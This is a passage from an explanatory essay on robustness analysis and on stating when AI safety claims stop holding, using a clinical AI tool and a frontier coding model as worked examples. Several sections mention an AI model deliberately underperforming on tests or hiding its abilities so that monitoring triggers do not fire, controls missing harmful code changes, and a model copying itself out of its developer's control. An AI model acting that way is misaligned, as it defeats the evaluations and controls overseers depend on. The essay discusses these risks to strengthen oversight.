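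Ben-Haim applies the same reasoning, without numbers, to two hypothetical systems for controlling nuclear weapons. The existing system relies mainly on human observation and decisions. The newer one uses automated sensors and artificial intelligence to assess threats, with people still involved. Experts predict that the newer system will be safer and more reliable, but they are less sure about it. If the existing system meets the requirements by a wide margin, Ben-Haim would keep it. If it only just meets them, he would favour the newer one, provided that it isn't too fragile. To judge this without a formula, he looks for qualities such as redundancy, quick recovery from failure and the ability to change methods. This is sensible advice, but two experts could easily disagree about how much redundancy is needed to make up for a system's novelty.

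### Sniedovich's criticism

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since late 2006 and calls it "voodoo decision theory". He argues that it isn't new and that it doesn't deal with severe uncertainty.

*The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) proves that info-gap robustness is a case of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, which Abraham Wald proposed in 1945. Suppose one sealed envelope holds either $201 or $202, and another holds one of several amounts between $2 and $500 million. Maximin picks the first envelope.

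The proof treats robustness as a game. The operator picks a value of h, and an opponent then picks the most harmful pair in U(h). The operator scores h if that pair meets the limit and 0 if it doesn't. The worst pair gives 8 errors at h = 1, so the operator scores 1, but about 10.6 errors at h = 1.3, so the operator scores 0. The highest score the operator can guarantee is 1.24, which is the tool's robustness.

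Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, adds that info-gap robustness is a reinvention of the "radius of stability", a measure from about 1960. This radius is the largest disturbance, in any direction, that a system can take without becoming unstable.

The second charge is more serious. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, calls a stability radius "utterly unsuitable" when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. The calculation covers only the region around the estimate, but info-gap theory is meant for cases where the estimate may be badly wrong. Sniedovich's 2007 paper also proves that the size of the full range makes no difference to the answer once the range extends past the point of failure. If only m is uncertain, for example, the largest tolerable m is 0.5 whether clinicians could at worst miss 60% of errors or all of them.

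A poor estimate can also change which option looks best. Sniedovich considers an investor who divides money between two assets and needs an average value of at least 10 per unit. If the investor estimates their values at 16 and 14, the best split under info-gap theory puts 60% into the first asset, with a robustness of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the best split is even, with a robustness of 14.1. An investor who is only guessing has no reason to prefer one split to the other. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, Sniedovich summarizes the objection as "garbage in, garbage out," meaning that an analyst can't get a reliable decision from a wild guess.

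### Replies to the criticism

Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, replied to Sniedovich in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. He argues that worst-case analysis is a way to find out how bad things can get, so the analyst has to say where the worst case lies. Info-gap theory is a way to find out how wrong a model can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, which the analyst can do without knowing the worst case. His example is long-range climate models, whose errors scientists may be unable to bound with any confidence.

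This doesn't refute the proof, because a method can be a special case of maximin and still need different information from the usual version. Some users of info-gap theory hold a similar view. Wintle and colleagues, quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), wrote that it "generalizes the maximin strategy". But the proof does count against Ben-Haim's statement, in a 2006 book, that the theory is "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Whether the method is new matters little to an operator who has to check a safety claim.

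Ben-Haim responds to the charge that the analysis is local by saying that this depends on the result. The analyst can be confident over a wide region if the tolerated error is large, but only near the estimate if it is small. Whether the error is large is "a judgment that the analyst must make".

It is hard to judge whether 124% is a lot without some idea of how wrong the estimate might be. In the first section, a change in the mix of patients raised p by 200%, and an experiment with deliberately hard cases suggested that m could be as high as 0.56. 124% looks modest against that evidence. But the comparison uses outside information about likely errors, and info-gap theory is supposed to be useful when such information is missing.

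Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. This is certainly true when one option succeeds in every case where the other does. The tool with the dose check meets the limit whenever the tool alone does, so it must be at least as likely to meet it. But the more robust option isn't always more likely to succeed. With p at 15 in 100,000 and m at 0.1, the dose check meets the limit of 10 and the confirmation screen doesn't, while with p at 5 in 100,000 and m at 0.5, the screen meets it and the dose check doesn't. Info-gap theory favours the screen at this limit, but the dose check could still be more likely to meet it if p is the rate more likely to be wrong.

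Ben-Haim cites evidence that animals looking for food and investors in financial markets often behave as info-gap theory recommends, and argues that competition would have eliminated those that bet badly. But foragers and investors make many similar bets and soon learn the results, while an operator deploying a new tool does not.

The ecologist Mark Burgman defends a more limited use of info-gap theory. Sniedovich quotes and disputes this defence in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008). Burgman points out that people eventually have to commit to one plan, such as buying land for a nature reserve or building a fence, and then want to know how far the world can differ from their estimate before the plan stops working. Sniedovich answers that ecologists don't use the theory this way. In the papers Sniedovich cites, some co-written by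 Burgman, they use it to choose decisions that are supposed to be robust under severe uncertainty.

### What the criticism means for a safety claim

The most useful outside assessment, also from ecology, is *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013), which reviews how ecologists use the method. It raises four concerns: the results are sensitive to the initial estimate, the analysis is local, the scaling of errors is arbitrary, and analysts bring in ideas of plausibility ad hoc. It also finds that ecologists mostly applied the method to errors in parameters and ignored links between parameters and errors in model structure, both of which can matter just as much. It advises against using the method by default but does not tell ecologists to abandon it.

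How much of this applies to an operator that doesn't use info-gap theory to choose anything, and only reports the error its claim can tolerate? The operator would say:

if p is at most 4.4 in 100,000 and m is at most 0.22, the expected number of uncaught serious errors is at most 10 a year.

The conditional claim is true even if the estimates of p and m were wild guesses, because they affect only which claim the operator reports. So "garbage in, garbage out" doesn't apply to it, although it would apply if the operator concluded that the tool is safe because it tolerates an error of 124%. Sniedovich allows for this distinction. He objects to presenting an analysis of the region around an estimate as if it took the whole uncertainty into account, not to the analysis itself.

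If the operator reports the tolerated error as a percentage, the figure depends on its estimates, which is a problem. If it had estimated p at 4 in 100,000 instead of 2, the tolerated error would be 58% instead of 124%, although the tool would be just as safe. Giving the actual values of p and m at the limit avoids most of this problem. Reporting the whole boundary, p × m = 1 in 100,000, is better still because it doesn't depend on the estimates or on how the errors scale. But this is possible only because the model has two uncertain inputs and a simple formula. With a simulator and 40 inputs, the operator would have to choose a scale for the errors, and should say which one it chose and why.

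The objection that the analysis is local still holds. The operator has shown that the claim is safe inside a certain region, but not that the world is likely to stay there. To argue that, it would need evidence about clinicians, patients and updates. It can't just call larger errors "implausible". In a passage that Sniedovich quotes, Hayes and colleagues call such appeals to plausibility "incompatible with the theory's core premise", because an analyst who knows which errors are plausible knows something about how wrong the estimate can be. This is a problem for info-gap theory as a complete theory of decisions under severe uncertainty, but not for an operator that uses one formula from it and gets its evidence elsewhere.

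Hayes and colleagues' finding about structure may be the most important warning, because the clinical tool's most worrying errors are structural rather than numerical. An operator who varied only p and m, each on its own scale, would make the same omission as the ecologists. The band around m allows for a link between p and m, but the operator would have to know that this is the band's purpose and check whether clinicians could fall outside it.

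### Info-gap theory and RDM on the same problem

RDM analysts search a wide range of futures for failures, while info-gap analysts start with one estimate and expand the set of possibilities around it until they reach the first failure. Both could reach the boundary p × m = 1 in 100,000, but info-gap analysts find only the point where the expanding set first touches it.

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) used both methods to compare possible paths for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might respond abruptly past some unknown threshold, and when policymakers might learn about the threshold over time. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues note that the methods also differ in how they treat gains and losses and how they handle imprecise probabilities.

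The similar recommendations are mildly reassuring, since the result didn't depend entirely on where the analysts started. But this was one problem, and Lempert helped develop one of the two methods. Only one of the methods starts from an estimate, so they should agree most when that estimate is reasonably good or when the same policy does well in almost every scenario. Their agreement on climate policy therefore doesn't show that they would agree about a tool whose users may suddenly stop checking its advice.

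Matrosov and colleagues (2013) and Roach and colleagues (2016) made similar comparisons in water planning. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares three versions of RDM on a standard test problem in which a town has to decide how much pollution to release into a shallow lake. Pollution brings economic benefits, but too much can permanently change the lake.

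The versions differ in how they find candidate policies. In the simplest, the analyst looks for policies that do well in one reference future and then tests them in many others. In another, the analyst repeats the search in futures where the first policies did badly. In the third, the analyst searches from the start for policies that do well across a set of futures. Versions that took robustness into account more during the search produced policies that were more robust in later tests but did worse in the individual reference futures. This loss is known as the price of robustness. Policies that adapt to new information were more robust, but they did not reduce this loss.

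Choosing between the two safeguards involves the same kind of trade. At the limit of 10, the confirmation screen tolerates more error in p and m together than the dose check does. But if the estimates are right, the operator that chooses the screen can expect 2 errors a year instead of 1.

### Why measures of robustness disagree

Bartholomew and Kwakkel, drawing on McPhail and colleagues (2018), explain that nearly all of the many proposed measures of robustness use the same inputs: a set of options, one or more outcomes that people care about, and a set of futures. The measures differ in how they turn these into a score. Some use an option's own results, while others, such as regret, compare it with the other options. Some give much more weight to extreme futures. They also differ in how they combine the results, for example by averaging them or measuring their spread.

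These choices can reverse a ranking. The table shows the two safeguards' scores over the ranges from the previous section, where p is between 1 and 10 in 100,000 and m is between 0.05 and 0.5. The last two rows don't use those ranges. They show the info-gap results for a limit of 10.

| Measure | Dose check | Confirmation screen | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors at the best estimate | 1 | 2 | Dose check |
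| Cases that meet the limit of 10, even sampling | 71% | 73% | Screen |
| Cases that meet the limit of 10, logarithmic sampling | 92% | 91% | Dose check |
| Average expected errors, even sampling | 7.6 | 7.2 | Screen |
| Most expected errors in any case | 25 | 14 | Screen |
| Largest regret, in errors | 11 | 7 | Screen |
| Tolerated error if p and m are both uncertain | 216% | 257% | Screen |
| Tolerated error if only p is uncertain | 900% | 400% | Dose check |

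The screen wins on five measures and the dose check on three, but these totals depend on which measures someone chose for the table, so the pattern of wins is more informative. The screen does well on measures that give weight to futures with a high m, which it protects against, while the dose check does well when m stays low and p is the main concern. The operator therefore most needs to find out whether clinicians are likely to miss many more errors than it estimates, and it can't learn this from any measure of robustness.

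The two safeguards meet the limit in nearly the same share of cases, but their worst cases (25 errors and 14) differ widely, as do the tolerances (900% and 400%). With a stricter limit of 5, the seventh row would also reverse, as the crossing curves showed.

"Robust" therefore means very little unless the claim includes the range of conditions it covers, the requirement it has to meet and the measure of robustness used. The operator could say that, with the dose check in place, the expected number of uncaught serious errors stays at or below 10 a year for every p up to 6.3 in 100,000 and every m up to 0.31. A hospital whose own audit suggests that its clinicians miss 40% of the tool's errors would then know that this claim doesn't cover it.

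## Saying when a claim stops holding

A hospital can compare its own audit with the operator's stated limits on p and m, but the result holds only for the day of the audit because both rates can change afterwards. An operator that wants people to rely on its claim for a year therefore has to say where the claim applies, how long it lasts and what would end it early. Planners and engineers have done this for decades.

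### Planning around assumptions

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start from an existing plan instead of a forecast. Their method has five steps:

1. Find the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force big changes to the plan.
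2. Pick out the vulnerable ones, which plausible events could overturn within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability.
4. Define shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption holds.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the important assumptions "load-bearing" and illustrates the steps with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. The assumption of good weather is load-bearing and vulnerable, and a forecast of rain is a signpost. Phoning ahead to reserve a table is a shaping action. If the car has been acting up, asking a neighbour today about borrowing theirs is a hedging action.

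The clinical tool's load-bearing, vulnerable assumption is that m stays near 0.1. The confirmation screen keeps m down, which makes it a shaping action. The dose check is a hedging action because it still blocks some errors if clinicians stop reading carefully.

Good signposts are hard to find. One Army scenario had the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman. Dewar and colleagues point out that even UN interventions in all of the next seven conflicts would not clearly show this. The oil company Shell found better signposts when it was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The project assumed that gas prices would stay high, and cheap Soviet gas could have undermined that assumption. Shell's planners identified politicians and economists who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan.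 In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

A signpost also has to be genuine. Dewar and colleagues mention military opponents who send false messages. Similarly, an AI model might deliberately do badly on a test, in which case a developer watching its scores would see no warning.

The method can't find every way a plan might fail, as Dewar acknowledges. Planners won't set up a signpost for an event they refuse to consider. Dewar's book opens with a group of American officers in 1940 listing events that might lead to war. One suggests a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismiss the idea without considering it.

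### Preparing the response in advance

Dynamic Adaptive Planning builds on this method. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel explain it in a chapter of the handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. The planner first defines success and the constraints, then assembles an initial plan and lists the conditions it needs to succeed. Third, the planner identifies actions to take immediately against the plan's weaknesses. Fourth, the planner chooses signposts and gives each one a trigger, the level at which somebody has to act. Finally, the planner prepares in advance the actions to take when a trigger is reached.

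A trigger can lead to four kinds of response. A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, a corrective action adjusts it, and a capitalizing action takes advantage of good news. A reassessment revisits the whole plan because its basic assumptions have failed.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, using made-up trigger levels. Schiphol depends heavily on the airline KLM, which might move its flights to Paris. If KLM moves 25% of them, the airport looks for other airlines. At 50% it converts its terminal to serve passengers who start or end their journeys in Amsterdam, and at 80% it reassesses the entire plan. The airport also starts work on a new runway, from plans it has already drawn up, if there are more than 50 days of strong crosswinds a year for two years in a row.

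An operator could likewise set graded responses, such as retraining clinicians at one level of m and suspending the claim at a higher one. Walker and colleagues admit that monitoring may be complicated and expensive, that the preparations may turn out to be unnecessary, and that politicians may not want to commit themselves in advance. A company that would lose revenue by suspending a product has a similar reason to keep its triggers vague.

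A related Dutch method first identifies the conditions under which a policy would fail, then uses scenarios to estimate when those conditions might occur. The Dutch government wanted such a method because new climate scenarios in 2006 had forced it to update plans based on the old ones. Like those failure conditions, the boundary p × m = 1 in 100,000 stays the same when the estimates change.

### Operating limits and run-time checks

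Manufacturers of automated vehicles limit their safety claims to certain roads, speeds and weather, which engineers call the operational design domain. Testing inside those limits isn't enough, because the vehicle also has to recognise when it is leaving them and work out what the change means for safe operation. Zou gives the examples of worsening visibility, falling confidence in the sensors and road conditions beyond the expected range.

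According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), an automated vehicle should always have a valid safety argument while it is on the road. The developer may have to update the argument if a safety indicator is breached or a new law or standard is introduced.

Engineers who have proved a system safe relative to a model can check, while the system runs, that the model still fits. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's method for generating these checks from the verified model, along with a proof that the checks are correct. One check compares the controller's decisions with those the model allows, and another compares the machine's observed behaviour with the model's predictions. If either check fails, the safety proof no longer applies, and the system switches to a fallback action.

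Mitsch and Platzer's example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose it holds 100 litres, contains 98, and has a controller that acts every 4 seconds. The controller may let in at most

(100 − 98) / 4 = 0.5 litres per second,

because at that rate the tank is exactly full when the controller next acts. The first check would reject any higher setting. But if a faulty valve lets in 0.75 litres per second, the tank holds 101 litres by the time the second check can notice, and it has already overflowed.

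The remedy is to leave a margin. If the engineer knows that the real flow never exceeds the setting by more than 0.25 litres per second, the controller can choose 0.25 instead of 0.5. At the second check, the level is then at worst 100 litres, where the model predicted 99, and the fallback opens the drain in time.

The guarantee still depends on assuming a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model between checks. *ModelPlex* acknowledges in a footnote that without such a limit, the fallback reduces the risk as well as it can but doesn't guarantee safety. This assumption is weaker than assuming that the model is right. Engineers can often support it with measurements of valves and pumps, but nobody has a comparable limit on how quickly clinicians can lose interest in checking.

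### A trigger for the clinical tool

Suppose the operator audits every consultation each quarter and finds every serious error, whether or not a clinician caught it. If p is 2 in 100,000, the operator expects 5 errors in 250,000 consultations. If p is about 4.5 in 100,000 and m is about 0.22, the edge of the tolerated error from the previous section, it expects about 11. The operator has to choose a threshold between 5 and 11 errors at which it will reopen the claim.

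| Trigger (errors in a quarter) | False alarm, per quarter | Catches the change within one quarter | Within two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 13% | 87% | 98% |
| 10 or more | 3% | 68% | 90% |
| 12 or more | 0.5% | 44% | 69% |

With a trigger at 10, the operator can expect a false alarm about once in eight years and has about a two-in-three chance of noticing the change in the first quarter. Missing it once isn't serious, because at the edge only about 2.5 errors a quarter get past clinicians, and the operator will probably have a second chance to notice before the yearly total reaches 10.

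These figures require a very thorough audit. If the operator checks only a tenth of consultations, it can expect to find 0.5 errors a quarter when the true error rate matches the estimate, and about 1.1 when the rate is at the edge. A trigger at 3 errors keeps false alarms near 1%, but it catches a rise to the edge in only about 10% of quarters.

The trigger also misses any rise in m, because the number of errors the tool makes doesn't depend on whether clinicians notice them. If clinicians stopped checking, the audit would still find about 5 errors a quarter, but all 5 would reach patients instead of one every two quarters. With the improved tool from the first section, which makes half as many errors, the audit would find only 2 or 3 a quarter, so the operator would see an improvement while the expected number reaching patients rose to the limit of 10 a year.

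A second trigger could count only the errors clinicians missed. If the estimate is right, there should be 0.5 of these a quarter on average, and a trigger set at 3 or more would give a false alarm in about 1% of quarters. If clinicians stopped checking the present tool, this trigger would fire in about 88% of quarters. With the improved tool it would fire in only about 46%, because there are fewer errors to count. The operator of a tool that seems safer therefore has to wait longer for evidence that nobody is checking it.

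Neither trigger helps much with the faulty update. About 190 serious errors in a week would certainly set off both, but the audit might not happen for another three months.

### Periods of validity for AI models

A claim can also end on a fixed date, so that it lapses even if nobody notices a change. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends asking developers how long a safety case is valid and why. It also recommends that the case include an argument about what observed behaviour would invalidate it, since developers are working to improve some of the abilities described there as missing.

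Google DeepMind has a rule for how long a test result holds. The reviewers report that the company's published information on Gemini 2.5 Pro describes "alert thresholds", set below the levels of ability that DeepMind considers critical. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level either. This works if abilities grow between tests by less than the gap between the two levels, so DeepMind needs evidence about the fastest plausible growth. A single unexpected jump could make the assumption false. The rule also covers only changes in the model. A new tool or a change in how employees supervise it could make the same model more dangerous without affecting its test scores.

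Stating a claim for a shorter period can make it look stronger than it is. If the chance of a faulty clinical update is 1 in 10 a year, it is about 1 in 40 a quarter. An operator that renews the claim every quarter on the same evidence still faces a 1 in 10 chance over the year. Renewal adds safety only if someone checks new evidence each time and is willing to refuse to renew.

Some claims should end when a particular event occurs. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications run on another company's language models, which that company may change without notice. The application's owner then can't freeze the version it tested. If the clinical tool works this way, its claim should name the model version and lapse when the supplier replaces it. The operator would also need a contract requiring the supplier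 to announce the change.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Researchers are trying to automate some of this with dynamic safety cases, which change as evidence arrives from operation. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), the developer marks the claims that depend on such evidence and links each one to a monitor. When a monitor detects a broken assumption, software can find the affected parts of the argument, so nobody has to reread all of it. New evidence can strengthen, weaken or reopen a claim.

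Most monitors only report whether something has crossed a limit. *CUBICS* (2026) criticises this because it doesn't show how confident to be about the probability of failure. The trigger in the clinical example is 10 errors in a quarter, so such a monitor would report "no violation" for both 5 errors and 9. But 5 errors are about nine times as likely at the estimate as at the edge, while 9 are about three times as likely at the edge as at the estimate.

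One alternative is to start with a probability for each claim and update it by Bayes' rule as the counts come in. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes earlier work of this kind and proposes its own way of updating confidence from safety indicators. It also mentions researchers who add a second layer of indicators to check whether the first is working. This is sensible because an operator could otherwise conclude that a tool is safe when the audit is broken. However, all these systems only update claims that somebody has already written down. If the safety case contains no claim about how carefully clinicians read, the systems have no such claim to weaken, however much data they collect.

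### What the EU Code asks developers to state

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the clearest official request for this kind of information. The Code is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act and is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter is for providers of models that pose "systemic risk". Before putting such a model on the market, a company that has signed the chapter gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must include the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold".

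If one of those conditions occurs, the company has grounds to update the report and must repeat its full risk assessment. Other grounds include a material change in the model's abilities or its use, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and new evidence that its test results don't apply in the real world. If the company changes a model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

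This comes close to a claim with triggers, but there are three weaknesses:

- The conditions don't have to be measurable. A company could write "if the model becomes significantly more capable", and nobody could say exactly when that had happened. The Code does require measurable levels for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so it could have done the same here.
- A condition that occurs doesn't suspend anything by itself. The company reassesses the risk and has to restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards, if it finds the risk unacceptable. It should update the report within "a reasonable amount of time", whereas it has two to fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.
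- The six-monthly update isn't required if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same. But a safety claim can fail because the world has changed around an unchanged model, as when clinicians stop checking. The other grounds for an update cover some of these cases, though only if the company notices them.

Outsiders may never see the conditions. The AI Office gets the full report, but companies have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and the Code doesn't list the conditions among the things a summary must contain.

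Even so, the requirement goes well beyond what companies had been writing voluntarily. In the 2025 scoring of 12 company frameworks described earlier, half got 0% for tracking how changes in the outside world affect risk.

### When the warning comes too late

A trigger is useful only if the error becomes visible early enough for someone to respond before the harm is done. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about robots and recommends specifying five things for every monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it is updated, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to act. The deadline is the easiest to forget. For the clinical tool, the operator can calculate the deadline from how quickly uncaught errors would reach 10.

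| Change | Uncaught errors | Time to reach 10 | Is a quarterly audit fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients raise p to 6 in 100,000 | 6 a year | 20 months | Yes |
| Clinicians stop checking | 20 a year | 6 months | Usually, if it counts missed errors |
| Faulty update | About 2.7 a day | Less than 4 days | No |

A faster audit would help with the update. The tool would make about 27 serious errors a day instead of the usual one every 18 days, so a daily check would almost certainly detect the increase on the first day. The operator would then have less than three days to withdraw the update. It could do that if someone on duty had the authority to switch the tool off, but probably not if a committee had to meet first.

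In such cases, Dewar and colleagues say planners can wait if they will have enough warning to carry out a response. If the warning will come too late, they should consider acting now. If there will be no warning, they can wait only if responding after the assumption has failed would still be quick enough to help. By this rule, the operator can wait for evidence about its patients, but it should release updates to 1% of consultations first, whatever its audits find.

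The objection therefore holds for sudden harm but mostly not for gradual change. It is most serious for the harms that worry AI developers most. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, argues that periodic monitoring is not enough when an assumption may fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action. If an AI agent can delete a hospital's records in a minute, checking its behaviour every hour doesn't protect them. The developer has to check each such action before it happens or deny the agent the access needed to take it.

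Monitors also fail, through gaps in coverage, out-of-date information or so many alerts that people stop reading them. Gopinath distinguishes between an assumption that nobody knows to be violated and one that somebody has confirmed. If an audit is three months late, the operator has no evidence that clinicians have stopped checking, but also no recent evidence that they still are. A claim that stays in force until someone reports a violation would remain in force despite the missed audit. The operator can prevent this by writing the claim so that it lapses if an audit is late.

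## Rewriting an AI safety claim, and the objections

"The tool causes at most 10 uncaught serious errors a year" is easy to remember, but readers can't tell whether 10 is an average or a ceiling for every year. The sentence also leaves out which version of the tool it covers, which kinds of patients the clinicians see, and what would make the claim stop applying. The operator can now add these details.

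| Part | Rewritten claim | What a reader can now dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The present version of the tool, in a million consultations, a tenth of them complicated | Whether local patients are sicker than that |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December | Whether the evidence stays valid for a year |
| Limit | The chance of 10 or more uncaught serious errors in the year is at most 1 in 50 | Whether 10 errors, or a 1 in 50 chance, is acceptable |
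| Model | Expected errors are N × p × m, with p at 2 in 100,000 and m at 0.1 | Whether m stays the same when the tool improves |
| Tolerated error | The limit holds while p × m is at most 4.1 in 1,000,000, about twice the estimate | Whether clinicians already miss more than a fifth of the errors |
| Failure region | The expected total reaches 10 when p × m reaches 1 in 100,000, for example at p = 4 in 100,000 and m = 0.25 | Whether some clinics are already near that point |
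| Confidence in the model | A 5% chance that the model is wrong, and a 20% chance of 10 or more errors if it is | Both guesses |
| Condition | Each update goes to 1% of consultations for its first week | Whether a week is long enough to notice a fault |
| Triggers | An audit that finds 10 serious errors in a quarter, or 3 that clinicians missed, suspends the claim; a late audit or a new model from the supplier ends it | Whether the operator will really audit 250,000 consultations a quarter |

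The highest acceptable p × m depends on how likely the model is to be wrong. If the model were certainly right, p × m could rise to 4.6 in 1,000,000 before the chance of 10 or more errors passed the operator's limit of 2%. But the two guesses about a wrong model, 5% and 20%, together add a risk of 1%. That uses half of the limit, so the highest acceptable p × m falls to about 4.1 in 1,000,000. If a reader puts the chance of a wrong model at 10%, the added risk is the whole 2%, and the tool fails even if both estimates are exactly right. The decision may therefore depend on this guess, which the short claim left out.

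The condition on updates matters even more, because without it the faulty update alone would bring the chance of 10 or more errors to about 10%, five times the limit.

A hospital can also put in its own figures. Suppose it estimates from an audit that clinicians miss 40% of the tool's errors. If that were true everywhere, the expected total would be 8, which sounds acceptable, but the chance of reaching 10 in a year would be about 28%. The hospital can't test the claim against its own records, because with 10,000 consultations a year it should expect only one uncaught serious error in 50 years at the operator's estimates, and one in 10 years at the edge of the failure region. Only an audit across all the clinics can distinguish these two rates soon enough to be useful. If checking a consultation takes two minutes, that audit would keep about 17 people busy full time, so the operator may not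 be willing to pay for it.

### The same exercise for a frontier model

Now take the claim "this model cannot cause severe harm in internal use", which resembles DeepMind's claim about Gemini.

| Part | Rewritten wording | Can a developer fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A single incident with losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths | Yes, by choosing a threshold |
| Use | A named version writes code for named teams, with listed tools and permissions | Yes |
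| Period | Three months, or until the version, tools or permissions change | Yes |
| Limit | A stated probability instead of "cannot" | It can state a figure but not support one |
| World model | Every route from the model's output to such an incident, and the share of harmful actions that each control stops | Partly; nobody can show that the list of routes is complete |
| Tolerated error | How much worse the controls can be before the probability passes the limit | **Not yet** |
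| Failure region | The conditions under which the limit fails | **Not yet, except in words**, such as "the model can change live software and nobody reviews the change" |
| Confidence in the argument | The chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of severe harm if it is | **Only as a guess** |
| Triggers | Events that suspend use, with a deadline and a person who has the authority to act | Partly; a model that hides its abilities would not set off a trigger based on tests |

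The tolerated error is missing because nobody knows how often the model will attempt something harmful. Suppose planted attacks show that the company's controls miss 1 harmful code change in 1,000, each independently of the others. If the model makes one attempt in three months, the chance that a harmful change gets through is 0.1%. If it makes 1,000 attempts in that time, the chance is about 63%. More tests of the controls would improve the estimate of the miss rate, but not of the number of attempts.

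Triggers for a coding model have a problem that the clinical tool mostly lacks. In the RobotCorp example, Barrett and colleagues raise three challenges about timing: the delay between detection and response, growth in the model's abilities while the claim is still in force, and code already in products the company has shipped, which taking the model offline does not remove.

Some triggers could come from outside the company. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying triggers to observable events, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. People would still need to agree on how to measure the second.

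### Attempts to use these methods for AI

Several people have proposed applying the methods of water and climate planners to AI. A series on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, introduces AI governance researchers to simulation models and ways of finding policies that work across many possible futures. Its first article, *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, calls traditional modelling ill-suited to political decisions, in which people dispute the facts and see the problem differently. The series explains how a study of AI governance could work but doesn't include one.

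Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that companies' policies focus on preventing harm and include few shared plans for when prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but then fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation is.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would maintain a set of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in those scenarios, at what threshold they would act and what resources they would use. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps between the plans. Mengesha cites robust decision making as a reason to prepare for many futures, but does not model any of them.

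*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes the general case against relying on predictions. It recommends that experts use several models and work out robust solutions with the people affected.

RAND has also tried a related method on AI. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop at which 12 participants imagined two good futures with AI in 2045 and worked out how society might have reached them. The organisers used historical cases, such as the monopolies of the late 19th century, to try to keep the discussion realistic. The participants suggested areas for policy but didn't test any policies, and most already had some connection to the organisers.

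The newest attempt, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to an analysis. It asks which abilities a government would need in many different AI crises. As a warning, it notes that influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was.

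They collected 28 scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. For each scenario, they asked whether a given capability would be needed, whether a competent government could use it without preparing in advance, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how much it would help and how much damage it would do to others. Then they ranked the capabilities under five decision rules, such as "helps without backfiring" and "helps and has no substitute".

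Mobilising government institutions and taking joint international action both ranked near the top under most of the rules, so a government could start on them before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions could do that in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model could do it in 32%, the highest share. All but one of the capabilities would need advance preparation.

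This was a small pilot. Team members did the ratings themselves, and they covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most twice each. They write that they hold the specific ranking "lightly." Their method borrows the idea of testing options across many futures, but it uses people's judgements instead of a simulator.

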